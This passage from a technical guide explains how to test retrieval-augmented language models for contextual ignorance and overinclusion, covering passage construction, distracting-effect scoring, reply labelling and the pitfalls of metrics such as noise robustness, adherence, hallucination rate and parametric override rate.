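The original passage already conflicts with a wrong memory answer, as the passage naming Harris does. If the memory answer is right, the tester has to create a conflict. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a false but plausible answer, using examples such as Lyon for the capital of France and Lhotse for the highest mountain. They replaced every occurrence of the true answer in the passage with the false one. The tester should check that the invented answer differs from the memory answer, because the two can coincide when the memory answer is wrong.

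Swapping names can leave a passage that doesn't make sense. Xie and colleagues give the example of replacing "Washington D.C." with "London", which produces a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Models given passages edited this way mostly kept their memory answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write whole new passages supporting the false answers, the models were highly receptive to those passages.

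In a test with swapped answers, part of the contextual ignorance may come from the editing, because the remaining text still points to the original answer. Newly written passages avoid this problem but may be more persuasive than what a search would return. In one passage, ChatGPT made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website as proof. Real passages that contradict a wrong memory answer have neither problem, but they exist only for questions the model gets wrong. If the test also needs swapped or generated passages, the tester should report adherence separately for each type.

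### Find passages that secretly contain an answer

A passage chosen as irrelevant may still answer the question. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 contexts chosen as irrelevant contain an answer that differs from the model's memory. A model that behaves perfectly will use those 60 answers, so the tester will record 60 cases of contextual overinclusion and an $R_{Ro}$ of 94%, while a model that ignores every passage will score 100%.

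The opposite mistake is to label a passage relevant when no answer follows from it. A model that correctly answers from memory is then marked down for contextual ignorance, while one that picks any plausible name from the passage is rewarded.

The simplest filter searches each passage for the answer's words. It misses passages that word the answer differently, sometimes only slightly, such as "Roosevelt" where the answer key has "President Roosevelt". It also picks up passages that mention the answer without implying it, as many in TriviaQA do. Li and colleagues therefore also required a TriviaQA passage to share enough words with the question and to pass a check by an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

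Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, needed to make sure that passages were irrelevant instead. They discarded a passage if it contained the correct answer's words or if an entailment model judged that it implied the statement "the answer to {question} is {answer}". A passage therefore had to pass both checks to count as irrelevant, just as it has to pass every check in the other filter to count as relevant.

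Entailment models make mistakes, but they can be accurate on simple passages. Xie and colleagues checked 200 of their model's decisions by hand and found that 99% were correct. Their passages had been generated to support particular answers, so messy search results may be harder to judge.

Li and colleagues measured how a weak filter on training data affects a model. They trained two models to follow the context and tested them on passages with altered answers. When word matching alone decided which TriviaQA passages were relevant, PaLM 62B gave the passage's answer 20% of the time and T5 XXL did so 51% of the time. Stricter filters raised these figures to 33% and 54%. Leaving TriviaQA out of the training data raised them to 52% and 69%, which suggests that the stricter filters still let through many passages that didn't support their answers. The same faults in a test set would make the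 scores wrong but leave the model unchanged.

Human labels are the best available check, though Li and colleagues warn that people make mistakes here too. Each label in SQuAD 2.0 applies to one question and one paragraph, so a second passage from the same article needs its own check.

All the filters that look for the correct answer can miss passages that imply a false one, and those passages are relevant too. One of Amiraz and colleagues' examples asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005. A passage that passed their filter reports that a later dubbed version aired there on September 29, 2007. It doesn't call this the first broadcast, but a reader with no other information could reasonably answer 2007. All seven models they tested were almost certain to give some answer when shown this passage.

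A person needs to read cases like this, and the passages that mislead every model are a good place to start. The tester should also search the irrelevant passages for the memory answer. If a passage mentions it, the tester can't tell from the model's reply whether the answer came from memory or from the passage.

### Decide whether to include random passages

Easy irrelevant passages are simple to make, since almost any random passage will do. Whether they do any harm has been disputed.

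*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) compares random passages with "distracting" ones, which a search ranks highly although they lack the answer. These correspond roughly to easy and hard passages. *Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the study, uses the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. The right passage says it was grey, and a distracting one says that his wife's horse was brown.

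Cuconasu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a passage containing the answer, directly before the question, and added other passages in front of it. With the answering passage alone, the model got 56.4% of questions right. Adding one distracting passage lowered this to 42.8%, but adding 14 random passages raised it to 58.6%. In a more realistic setup with four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. They recommended retrieving only a few passages and filling the remaining space with random text.

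Even in their own results, the benefit of adding random passages depended on the model and the order of the passages. When the answering passage came first, farthest from the question, adding four random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 31.1%. Random passages lowered the accuracy of another model, Falcon, even when the answering passage was next to the question.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original findings and then varied the setup. Cuconasu and colleagues had limited replies to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to answer in at most five, or to write "NO-RES" if no document had the answer. They also hadn't used the chat format that some of the models were trained on. With this setup unchanged, 14 random passages lowered the accuracy of newer models such as Mistral (from 75.9% to 72.4%) and Qwen2.5 (from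 59.6% to 52.3%).

Llama 3 appeared to improve from 14.6% with no random passages to 68.7% with twelve, but adding the passages coincided with a change in how it filled in the form. Placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by the instruction to extract at most five tokens, made up 73.6% of its outputs.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, raised the token limit from five to 100 and removed the NO-RES option. Accuracy rose for all five models, and adding 14 random passages now lowered it by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. With a second prompt wording, however, the random passages still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about two points. Random documents also lowered accuracy on NoisyBench, a separate benchmark.

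Most of these experiments included a passage with the answer, so they don't measure $R_{Ro}$, which needs contexts with no answer. They do show that a tester shouldn't assume random passages are harmless. It is worth running easy and hard passages as separate conditions, and checking for cut-off or malformed replies before attributing any change in the results to the passages.

### Measure how distracting a passage is

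Hard passages vary a great deal in how much they mislead a model. Amiraz and colleagues score this with the *distracting effect*. They show the model one irrelevant passage $p$ with the question $q$, and tell it to answer from the passage, not to use its own knowledge, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The score is

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to abstaining. They estimate it from the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to write out a reply. A score near 0 means that the model would almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 that it would almost certainly answer.

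One of their questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). Given a passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films, Llama-3.1-8B abstained with probability 0.969, so the passage's distracting effect was $1 - 0.969 = 0.031$. A second passage describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. With this passage, the probability of abstaining fell to 0.6875, so the distracting effect was about 0.31. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the second passage had a distracting effect of 0.97.

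Both passages are hard in the sense that they are on the question's topic. Amiraz and colleagues instead use "hard" for passages that score above 0.8 and "weak" for those that score below 0.2. To avoid confusion, we can call their two groups *strongly distracting* and *weakly distracting*.

### Find or generate distracting passages

A test should take its irrelevant passages from the search system that the product will use. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher a search system ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting the passage tended to be. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top results, made the irrelevant passages among the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both rank highly has much in common with a real answer, so it is likely to mislead the language model too. A better search system may return fewer irrelevant passages, but those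 that remain are likely to be more distracting.

For more variety, they also built a search that subtracts the vector of the correct answer from the vector of the question, to find passages close to the question but far from its answer. These passages were less distracting on average than those from the ordinary search, but they included some that the ordinary search had missed.

A small collection may hold no distracting passage for a question. Amiraz and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write four kinds:

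- **Related topic:** the passage discusses something close to the question. For Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it gives his son's.
- **Hypothetical:** it describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For the traditional gift on a fifth wedding anniversary, it has ancient Roman couples going on a week-long hunting trip.
- **Negation:** it states a wrong answer and denies it, for example by calling it a common misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings.
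- **Modal statement:** it offers a wrong answer as uncertain, for example that the pyramids "may have been built" with a sloping embankment.

Modal statements were the most distracting of the four types on average, and related-topic passages the least. Ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but another method produced it for about 48% of questions. A test that uses only search results will therefore miss some of the passages a model handles worst. Negations and modal statements also need to be labelled carefully, because a tester has to decide whether "may have been built" counts as an answer.

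The scores come from passages shown alone, but they also predict harm when the answer is present. Amiraz and colleagues paired the answering passage for each Natural Questions item with a weakly or strongly distracting one, tried both orders and averaged the accuracy. For five of the models, the losses in percentage points were:

| Model | Accuracy with the answering passage alone | Lost to a weakly distracting passage | Lost to a strongly distracting passage |
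|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

One strongly distracting passage lowered scores by about 6 to 11 points across all seven models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost nearly as much as the 8-billion one, so the larger size helped little. These losses are a reason to put a strongly distracting passage into some of the conflicting contexts as well. Otherwise the test will miss overinclusion of the "Mark Kelly" kind, where the context contains the right answer but the model picks something else.

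### Allow for models that won't abstain

The distracting effect depends on the model following the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often answered with whatever the passage contained instead, so its scores clustered near 1. This makes nearly every passage look strongly distracting, when the high scores mostly reflect the model's failure to abstain. Scoring a few random passages first will reveal this problem, because a model that follows the instruction should abstain on almost all of them.

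A model may also answer from memory even though the prompt forbids it. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would raise the scores of all passages for a question about equally, so the passages can still be ranked. That is reasonable for ranking, but their cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 apply across questions, so a well-known fact could push a harmless passage past a cut-off. The score also can't be used as a rate of contextual overinclusion, because it counts every failure to abstain, including the memory answers that the fallback rule requires.

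The score needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. A tester can estimate it by asking the model repeatedly and counting how often it abstains, or use another model's scores. Amiraz and colleagues found that different models ranked passages very similarly, and argue that how distracting a passage is depends largely on the passage itself. Individual scores can still differ widely. A passage on the origins of "Roses are red" scored 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 with Llama-3.3-70B. Another model's scores are good enough for finding candidates, but the tester should check the cut-offs on the model being tested.

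If the test compares several models, it is fairer to select passages using the average score across all the models, or the scores of a model outside the comparison, than the scores of just one of the compared models. Passages picked because they mislead one model will make that model look worse than the others.

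## Label the answers and compute the error rates

After the model has answered every question with the passages provided, the tester has to work out where each answer came from by checking whether it matches the memory answer, a passage, both or neither. Only some of these outcomes are errors. Published measures count the outcomes differently, so the same set of replies can score 42% for robustness under one definition and 69% under another.

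### Match each reply with the memory answer and the passages

Under the fallback rule, the labels are:

| What the reply matches | Irrelevant context | Conflicting context |
|---|---|---|
| The context's answer | (empty) | right |
| The memory answer | right | contextual ignorance |
| Some other detail in the passages | contextual overinclusion | contextual overinclusion |
| A phrase for abstaining | abstention | abstention |
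| None of these | something else | something else |

A program can do most of the matching, but it needs a rule for replies that word an answer differently. Li and colleagues counted the words that the reply and the answer shared, leaving out common ones such as "the". When the context was conflicting, they classified a reply as following the context if it contained more than 80% of the words in the context's answer. They used a threshold because they had no list of alternative wordings for their invented answers.

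For irrelevant contexts, they reversed the comparison and looked for the reply's words in the passage. They counted a reply as successfully avoiding the passage if less than 50% of its words appeared there. In the Norman art example, the passage contains both "stonework" and "metalwork", so a reply consisting of those two words fails.

Both tests can mislabel ordinary replies. "Harris" has only half the words of "Kamala Harris", so it fails the 80% test, while "Kamala Harris was not the candidate" passes. Extra words can mislead the 50% test. Given the 1968 passage, the reply "My best guess from general knowledge is Humphrey" has five words that count, and if only "Humphrey" is in the passage, the reply is scored as a success. It is safer to cut each reply down to its short answer before matching. Li and colleagues did this when they collected memory answers, ending each one at the first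 punctuation mark or line break. They also recorded "I don't know", "unsure" and "?" as the same reply.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025), a benchmark of methods for changing how models use context, compares only a single token per answer. For a question about where the television series *The Crossing* is filmed, "British" stands for British Columbia and "New" for New York City, so a model that was about to write "New Zealand" would also match "New". When the passage was a table of facts without the filming location, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model changed its answer from "Canada" to "Information". That may have been the start of an abstention such as "Information not provided", but one token isn't enough to tell.

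Some replies don't fit neatly under any of the main labels. Hagström and colleagues had the same model complete the sentence "The White Stripes originated in". Its memory answer was "Detroit", but after an irrelevant passage claiming that a Japanese comic was created in Denmark, it answered "Michigan". They scored this as a failure because "Michigan" isn't in the passage and doesn't match the memory answer. But Detroit is in Michigan, so a person might reasonably decide that the model gave a less specific version of its memory answer. The tester needs a rule for such cases before labelling begins, and should read a sample of the "something else" replies to find them.

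A true answer can also come from a passage that doesn't support it. Hagström and colleagues found that 244 of the irrelevant contexts from Natural Questions, or 14%, led at least five of nine models to switch to the correct answer. Some of these contexts probably contain the answer and are mislabeled. Others contain only a page heading, such as "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon. A model that copies this heading is right, but it has taken its answer from text that doesn't answer the question. This fits the definition of contextual overinclusion, though it's worth counting separately because it does the user no harm.

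### Set aside answers that both sources share

Matching can't identify the source of an answer when the model's memory and the context give the same one. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for documents that overlap with a model's training data. The model can write text entirely from memory that looks faithful to the document, and the output is the same as if it had used the document. The paper proposes comparing the model's internal representations with and without the context, which requires access to the model's internals.

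A citation doesn't settle the question either, because a model can cite a passage without having used it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes van Dort and Heuss's finding that a model with 8 billion parameters generated citations by shallow rules, in parallel with the answer.

Questions whose context agrees with the model's memory should stay out of both error rates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contexts agree with the model's memory and the model gives the shared answer every time. If it follows the context in 64% of the 800 conflicts, its adherence over all 1,000 would appear to be 71%. The agreeing contexts are still useful for detecting over-refusal, because a model that abstains on them could have answered from either source.

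Questions with few possible answers cause a similar problem. If the only options are yes and no, and the context contradicts the memory answer, even a random guess will match one of the two. Questions answered with a name, date or place make better tests, because a model is unlikely to guess the context's answer.

### Change the passage and ask again

A match shows that the reply and the passage share some words, but it doesn't show that the model took them from the passage. The name "Hubert Humphrey" is in the 1968 passage, but the model also knows it from training and could have recalled it because the passage mentioned that election. Two further runs can separate these explanations:

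1. **Remove the suspected passage.** Leave the other passages in the same order and ask again. If the reply goes back to "Joe Biden", the passage was affecting the answer.
2. **Alter the suspected detail.** Put the passage back, replace "Hubert Humphrey" with another name, such as "Edmund Muskie", and ask again. If the reply changes to "Edmund Muskie", the model is copying the name from the passage. If it stays "Hubert Humphrey", the name is coming from memory, even if the passage's topic brought it to mind.

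*Cited but Unused* bases its method for tracing an answer's source on this kind of substitution, and reports that the measurement has to focus on the disputed token.

Both runs need a control, since replies can change for other reasons. The tester can remove or edit a passage that nobody suspects and see how often the reply changes. If it changes in 10% of cases, a single changed reply is weak evidence, and the tester should repeat each run several times. Removing a passage may have no effect because another passage contains the same detail. After an edit, the model may keep its first answer because the edit left clues to the original name, as with the Washington Monument in London.

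When the model's memory and the passage give the same answer, substitution may not show which one the model used. If both give "Kamala Harris", the tester can change the name in the passage and see whether the reply uses the new name. But the change makes the sources disagree, and the model may have relied on memory in the original run because they agreed.

The extra runs take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to do them only on a random sample of the replies labelled as overinclusion. If the model copies the altered detail in 90 of 100 sampled cases, the tester can reduce the overinclusion rate by a tenth.

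### Calculate adherence and noise robustness

Written as formulas, Zhang and colleagues' measures of adherence and noise robustness are:

$$R_{Ad} = \frac{\text{replies that match the context's answer}}{\text{conflicting contexts}}$$

$$R_{Ro} = \frac{\text{replies that match the memory answer}}{\text{irrelevant contexts}}$$

Higher is better for both, and neither is an error rate. Subtracting them from 1 doesn't give the error rates either, because the remainder also includes abstentions and invented answers. The errors need their own counts:

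$$\text{ignorance rate} = \frac{\text{replies that match the memory answer}}{\text{conflicting contexts}}$$

$$\text{overinclusion rate} = \frac{\text{replies built from a detail that doesn't answer the question}}{\text{contexts of that kind}}$$

The overinclusion rate has to be calculated twice, once for irrelevant contexts and once for conflicting ones.

Hagström and colleagues use a *binary context utilisation* score (BCU), which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for any other. The right prediction is the token that the context supports if the context is relevant, and the token that the model predicted without any context if it is irrelevant. BCU averaged over conflicting contexts is therefore a one-token version of $R_{Ad}$, and its average over irrelevant contexts is a one-token version of $R_{Ro}$. It has the same limitation, because a 0 doesn't show which mistake the model made.

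DRUID, one of the three datasets, needs separate treatment. It gives the model a claim and some evidence, and asks whether the evidence supports the claim. Many of its "conflicting" contexts contain too little evidence to decide, and the correct answer is then "None". A high score on these contexts partly reflects how readily the model abstains, so it isn't comparable with $R_{Ad}$ on ordinary questions.

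Their *continuous context utilisation* score (CCU) measures how far the context changes the probability of the right token. Let $p_0$ be its probability without the context and $p_1$ its probability with it. Nearly all of their worked examples fit this formula, allowing for rounding:

$$\text{CCU} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_1 \ge p_0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0} & \text{if } p_1 < p_0 \end{cases}$$

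The score runs from −1, when the context removes all the token's probability, to 1, when the context makes the token certain. In the White Stripes example, the irrelevant passage lowered the probability of "Detroit" from 0.53 to 0.01, for a score of −0.97. With a modified way of choosing tokens, the probability fell only to 0.12, for a score of $(0.12 - 0.53)/0.53 = -0.77$. The model answered "Michigan" both times, so BCU was 0 for both methods, but the higher CCU shows that the modified method preserved more of the memory answer's probability.

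CCU doesn't show where the lost probability went. Here most of it went to "Michigan" rather than "Denmark", the place named in the passage, so even a score near −1 isn't evidence of overinclusion. Like the distracting effect, CCU requires token probabilities.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 irrelevant and 1,000 conflicting contexts and labels the replies as follows. All the numbers are invented.

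| Reply | Irrelevant contexts | Conflicting contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Context's answer | (empty) | 640 |
| Memory answer | 420 | 230 |
| Wrong detail from a passage | 310 | 80 |
| Abstention | 180 | (included below) |
| Something else | 90 | 50 |

The rates are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness, $R_{Ro}$ | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Overinclusion, irrelevant contexts | 310 / 1,000 | 31% |
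| Abstention, irrelevant contexts | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |
| Something else, irrelevant contexts | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Adherence, $R_{Ad}$ | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Ignorance | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |
| Overinclusion, conflicting contexts | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Something else, conflicting contexts | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |

A reader who had only $R_{Ro}$ might conclude that the model built its answer from irrelevant text in the other 58% of cases. The true overinclusion rate is 31%. The remaining 27 points are the abstentions (18%) and the "something else" replies (9%):

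$$1 - R_{Ro} = 58\% = 31\% + 18\% + 9\%$$

The same mistake is possible with adherence, though it is smaller here. The model failed to give the context's answer in 36% of conflicting contexts, but it answered from memory in only 23%.

Li and colleagues' looser definition of robustness gives a much better score for the same replies, because the abstentions and the "something else" replies join the memory answers as successes:

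$$\frac{420 + 180 + 90}{1{,}000} = 69\%$$

This assumes that the word-overlap test labels every reply correctly. The gap between 42% and 69% comes entirely from the definitions, so readers can't compare robustness figures from different papers without checking how each paper treats abstentions.

It is also best not to combine the two overinclusion rates, because the result depends on how many contexts of each kind the tester used. Here the combined rate is 390 out of 2,000 replies, or 19.5%. If the same model had been given only 200 irrelevant contexts and made 62 overinclusion errors on them, the combined rate would have been $(62 + 80)/1{,}200 = 11.8\%$.

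Finally, each rate has a margin of error. With 1,000 independent contexts, the 95% margin on an overinclusion rate of 31% is about 2.9 percentage points. With 100 contexts it is about 9 points, which could hide a real difference between two models.

### Rates for a model that should abstain

Under the context-only rule, the right response to an irrelevant context is to abstain, so $R_{Ro}$ would reward the wrong behaviour. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) provides two rates for this case. Its dataset, NoMIRACL, contains over 56,000 questions in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions and judged up to ten retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. In the non-relevant part of the dataset, none of the passages answers the question. For example, a search for what the AC button on a calculator stands for returned a page on AC voltage controllers and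 another on calculators that doesn't explain the button. In the relevant part, at least one passage contains the answer.

The model reads the passages and has to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know":

| Reply | Non-relevant passages | At least one relevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, answer is present" | false positive (FP) | true positive (TP) |
| "I don't know" | true negative (TN) | false negative (FN) |

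$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

Either rate can be misleading without the other. Llama-2-70B had an average error rate below 10%, one of the lowest in the test. But on the English questions, it replied "Yes" to all of the relevant cases and to 97.6% of the non-relevant ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Mixtral had the lowest average hallucination rate, 17.4%, but an error rate above 40%.

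Changing the prompt also moved the two rates in opposite directions. For Mistral-7B, the averages over all 18 languages were:

| Prompt | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Cast the model as an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% |
| Repeat the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Ask for an explanation first | 30.3% | 33.8% |

None of the three changes improved both rates. Reporting only the error rate could make the repeated instructions look like a large improvement, even though they led the model to report finding an answer in more than half of the non-relevant cases.

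These rates differ from the rates of overinclusion and ignorance. The model only has to report whether an answer is present, so a false positive shows that it misjudged the passages but not which detail it would have used. A false negative isn't contextual ignorance, because the model hasn't answered from memory. Some models ignored the format and gave an answer anyway. On relevant English questions, Thakur and colleagues attribute 42.0% of the replies from Aya-101, a multilingual model, to its "implicit memory". The test can't confirm this because it doesn't include a run without passages.

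Replies that fit neither option can also distort the rates. On the non-relevant English questions, Llama-2-13B repeated the question or instructions 64.8% of the time, replied "Yes" 34.8% of the time and never replied "I don't know". Its hallucination rate is 100% if the tester excludes the repetitions, but about 35% if the tester divides by all the questions. The number of invalid replies should therefore appear beside the rates.

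Some of the recorded errors may also have come from truncating the passages. Thakur and colleagues kept only the first 375 tokens of each passage so that ten would fit in the prompt. If the answer came later in the passage, "I don't know" was the right reply given the text in the prompt, but the formula counts it as an error.

The invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Under the context-only rule, the same 1,000 replies to irrelevant contexts would score as follows:

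| Reply | Number | Fallback rule | Context-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | 420 | right | unsupported answer |
| Wrong detail from a passage | 310 | overinclusion | overinclusion |
| Abstention | 180 | abstention | right |
| Something else | 90 | something else | something else |

The share of correct replies falls from 42% to 18%, while overinclusion stays at 31%. If every attempt to answer counts as a "Yes", the hallucination rate is $820/(820 + 180) = 82\%$. More than half of those 820 replies are memory answers, which would have counted as correct under the fallback rule.

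On the conflicting contexts, the error rate would count only abstentions. Even if all 50 "something else" replies were abstentions, the error rate would be only 5%, although the model failed to give the context's answer 36% of the time. This rescoring only illustrates the arithmetic, because a model given a context-only prompt would have replied differently.

### Count the known answers that the model loses

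Some researchers instead measure how often a model answers a question correctly without passages and incorrectly with them. This is simpler because they need an answer key but don't have to decide where each answer came from.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, calls this the *parametric override rate* (POR). Let $W$ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly without passages, and $E_c$ the questions in $W$ that it gets wrong with passages of type $c$. Then:

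$$POR_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|W|}$$

Yigit-Sert took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Each model answered again with three passages. The "clean" passages came from a Wikipedia search that used both the question and its correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false passages, with instructions to contradict the correct answer in the style of an encyclopaedia. Yigit-Sert prompted the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages disagreed, and judged the answers by hand.

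| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models lost about two-fifths of their correct answers even when all the passages were clean. Yigit-Sert suggests that the passages interfered with the knowledge stored in the models, and that some passages may have been noisy or incomplete because an automatic search chose them.

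Some of the losses may also have occurred because the model's answers from memory vary between runs. Yigit-Sert counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in a single run without passages, at a temperature of 0.2, so the experiment can't show how many losses the passages caused.

The counts are also small. For GPT-4o, 37.8% is 28 of 74 questions and 41.9% is 31, so adding one false passage led to three more wrong answers. The Llama percentages fit a total of 48 questions, not the stated 49. Llama's error rate also didn't rise steadily, since it fell by one question at the last step.

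POR has a larger problem when the passages are false, because it counts following the context as a loss. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model answered 86 billion from memory and 97 billion after reading the false passages. Under the fallback rule, 97 billion is the right answer when the context gives that figure. A model that always followed the context would have 100% adherence and, with three false passages, a 100% POR. A low POR in that condition could indicate contextual ignorance. The measure suits a tester who cares whether the answer is true, but it doesn't distinguish a model that misread its passages from one that followed them correctly.

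Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, use nearly the same formula for what they call *parametric memory suppression*. The difference is in the retrieval. Their models could search up to five times, and after each search they either wrote a new query or gave a final answer. The suppression rate is:

$$PSR = \frac{\text{questions right without passages but wrong with repeated searches}}{\text{questions right without passages}}$$

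Researchers tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, because one compound can have several names and formulas. The suppression rate averaged 6.7%. It was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.7%) and highest for Mistral Large (14.1%), followed by Llama 3.3 70B (11.7%).

These losses were small compared with the gains. Mistral Large answered 32.3% of the questions correctly without passages, or about 383. Its suppression rate was 14.1%, so it lost about 54 of them. With repeated searches, it answered 75.3% correctly, or about 893, so it must have gained about 564 that it had previously got wrong. A suppression rate should always appear with the number of questions gained, or retrieval will look harmful even though it more than doubled the model's score.

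Astaraki and colleagues conclude that models with high rates often discard correct knowledge in favour of misleading passages, but the rate alone can't establish this. They offer three possible causes: a bias towards text supplied by the user, uncertainty caused by conflicting or fragmentary evidence, and an early irrelevant passage that misdirects later searches. Their comparison doesn't separate these causes. GPT-4o also wrote 9 tokens on average without passages and 449 with repeated searches, so some answers may have changed because the model worked through the question at greater length, rather than because of the passages.

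The 6.7% and Yigit-Sert's 37.8% don't show that repeated searching is safer, because the studies used different questions, models, passages and judges. Both measures also exclude from the denominator questions where the model's memory is wrong and a passage has the right answer. They therefore can't detect contextual ignorance on the questions where correcting the model matters most.

A model can also fail to give an answer it could produce from memory, even without overinclusion. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages. (The run without passages used a different instruction, so the comparison isn't exact.) With ordinary search results, the model failed on eight questions that it could answer from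 memory, mostly because the search hadn't retrieved the answer. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

The 147 abstentions would look like a severe failure by either measure of lost answers. $R_{Ro}$ would be 0% because the model never gave its memory answer, but the overinclusion rate would also be 0%. All 147 replies were correct under the context-only rule, which the model had been told to follow.

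A tester who uses POR or the suppression rate can avoid most of this confusion by giving each lost answer one of the labels from the start of this section. The tester can then separately count abstentions, details copied from irrelevant text, and answers supported by a false passage.

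## Compare the error rates with noise robustness

A model that never uses its retrieved passages can't be misled by them, so it will get a perfect score on some tests of noise robustness, but it will fail every question where a passage should have corrected its memory. Testers therefore need to interpret noise robustness alongside adherence and the two error rates. They also need to know which test produced the score, because researchers use "noise robustness" for at least three abilities: keeping the answer from memory when every passage is irrelevant, finding the right answer among irrelevant passages, and doing no worse with retrieval than without it.

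### Finding the answer among irrelevant passages

The rate $R_{Ro}$ that Zhang and colleagues use covers only contexts without an answer, so it can detect contextual overinclusion but not contextual ignorance.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use "noise robustness" for something else. Their benchmark, RGB, has 600 basic questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They call a passage noisy if it is about the question but has no information about the answer, which makes it a hard irrelevant passage. The model gets five passages per question, and the noise ratio is the share that are noisy. At a ratio of 0.8, one passage has the answer and four don't. A reply is correct if it contains the exact answer. Three of the six models scored as follows in English:

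| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.3% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.3% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.3% | 89.7% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 57.3% |

These models date from 2023, so the pattern of decline is more useful than the scores themselves. Most of the decline comes at the last step, when only one passage contains the answer. The total stays at five passages, so each step replaces a passage containing the answer with a noisy one. The scores therefore don't distinguish the effect of more noise from the effect of fewer passages with the answer.

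Several of the wrong answers that Chen and colleagues print are overinclusion of the "Mark Kelly" kind. When asked for the name of Apple's headset, ChatGLM2-6B answered "Apple Reality Pro", a name from passages reporting rumours, although another passage named the Vision Pro. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, it gave the revenue from cars alone. RGB is much less useful for finding contextual ignorance, because the models rarely had a remembered answer to give instead of one from the passages. Chen and colleagues wrote the questions from recent news to keep the models' memories from affecting the results.

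RGB tests wholly irrelevant contexts separately, in a test called "negative rejection" that applies the context-only rule. The best model declined to answer 45% of the English questions, with ChatGPT judging what counted as a refusal. Its answers to the other 55% could be overinclusion or could come from memory. A model that followed the fallback rule perfectly and had an answer from memory for every question would score 0%, while the model in *In RAG We Trust?* that always abstained would score 100%.

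Some tests also count false passages as noise, which puts robustness in direct conflict with adherence. In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) replace the correct answer in some passages with a wrong one. They keep a correct passage in the same context, so the context supports two answers, a case that Zhang and colleagues exclude. RGB's test of "counterfactual robustness" gives the model false passages on questions it can usually answer, with a warning that the documents may contain errors. ChatGPT's accuracy on the English questions was 89% without passages and 9% with them. Chen and colleagues count an answer that follows a false passage as a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who used RGB's false passages to measure $R_{Ad}$, count it as a success.

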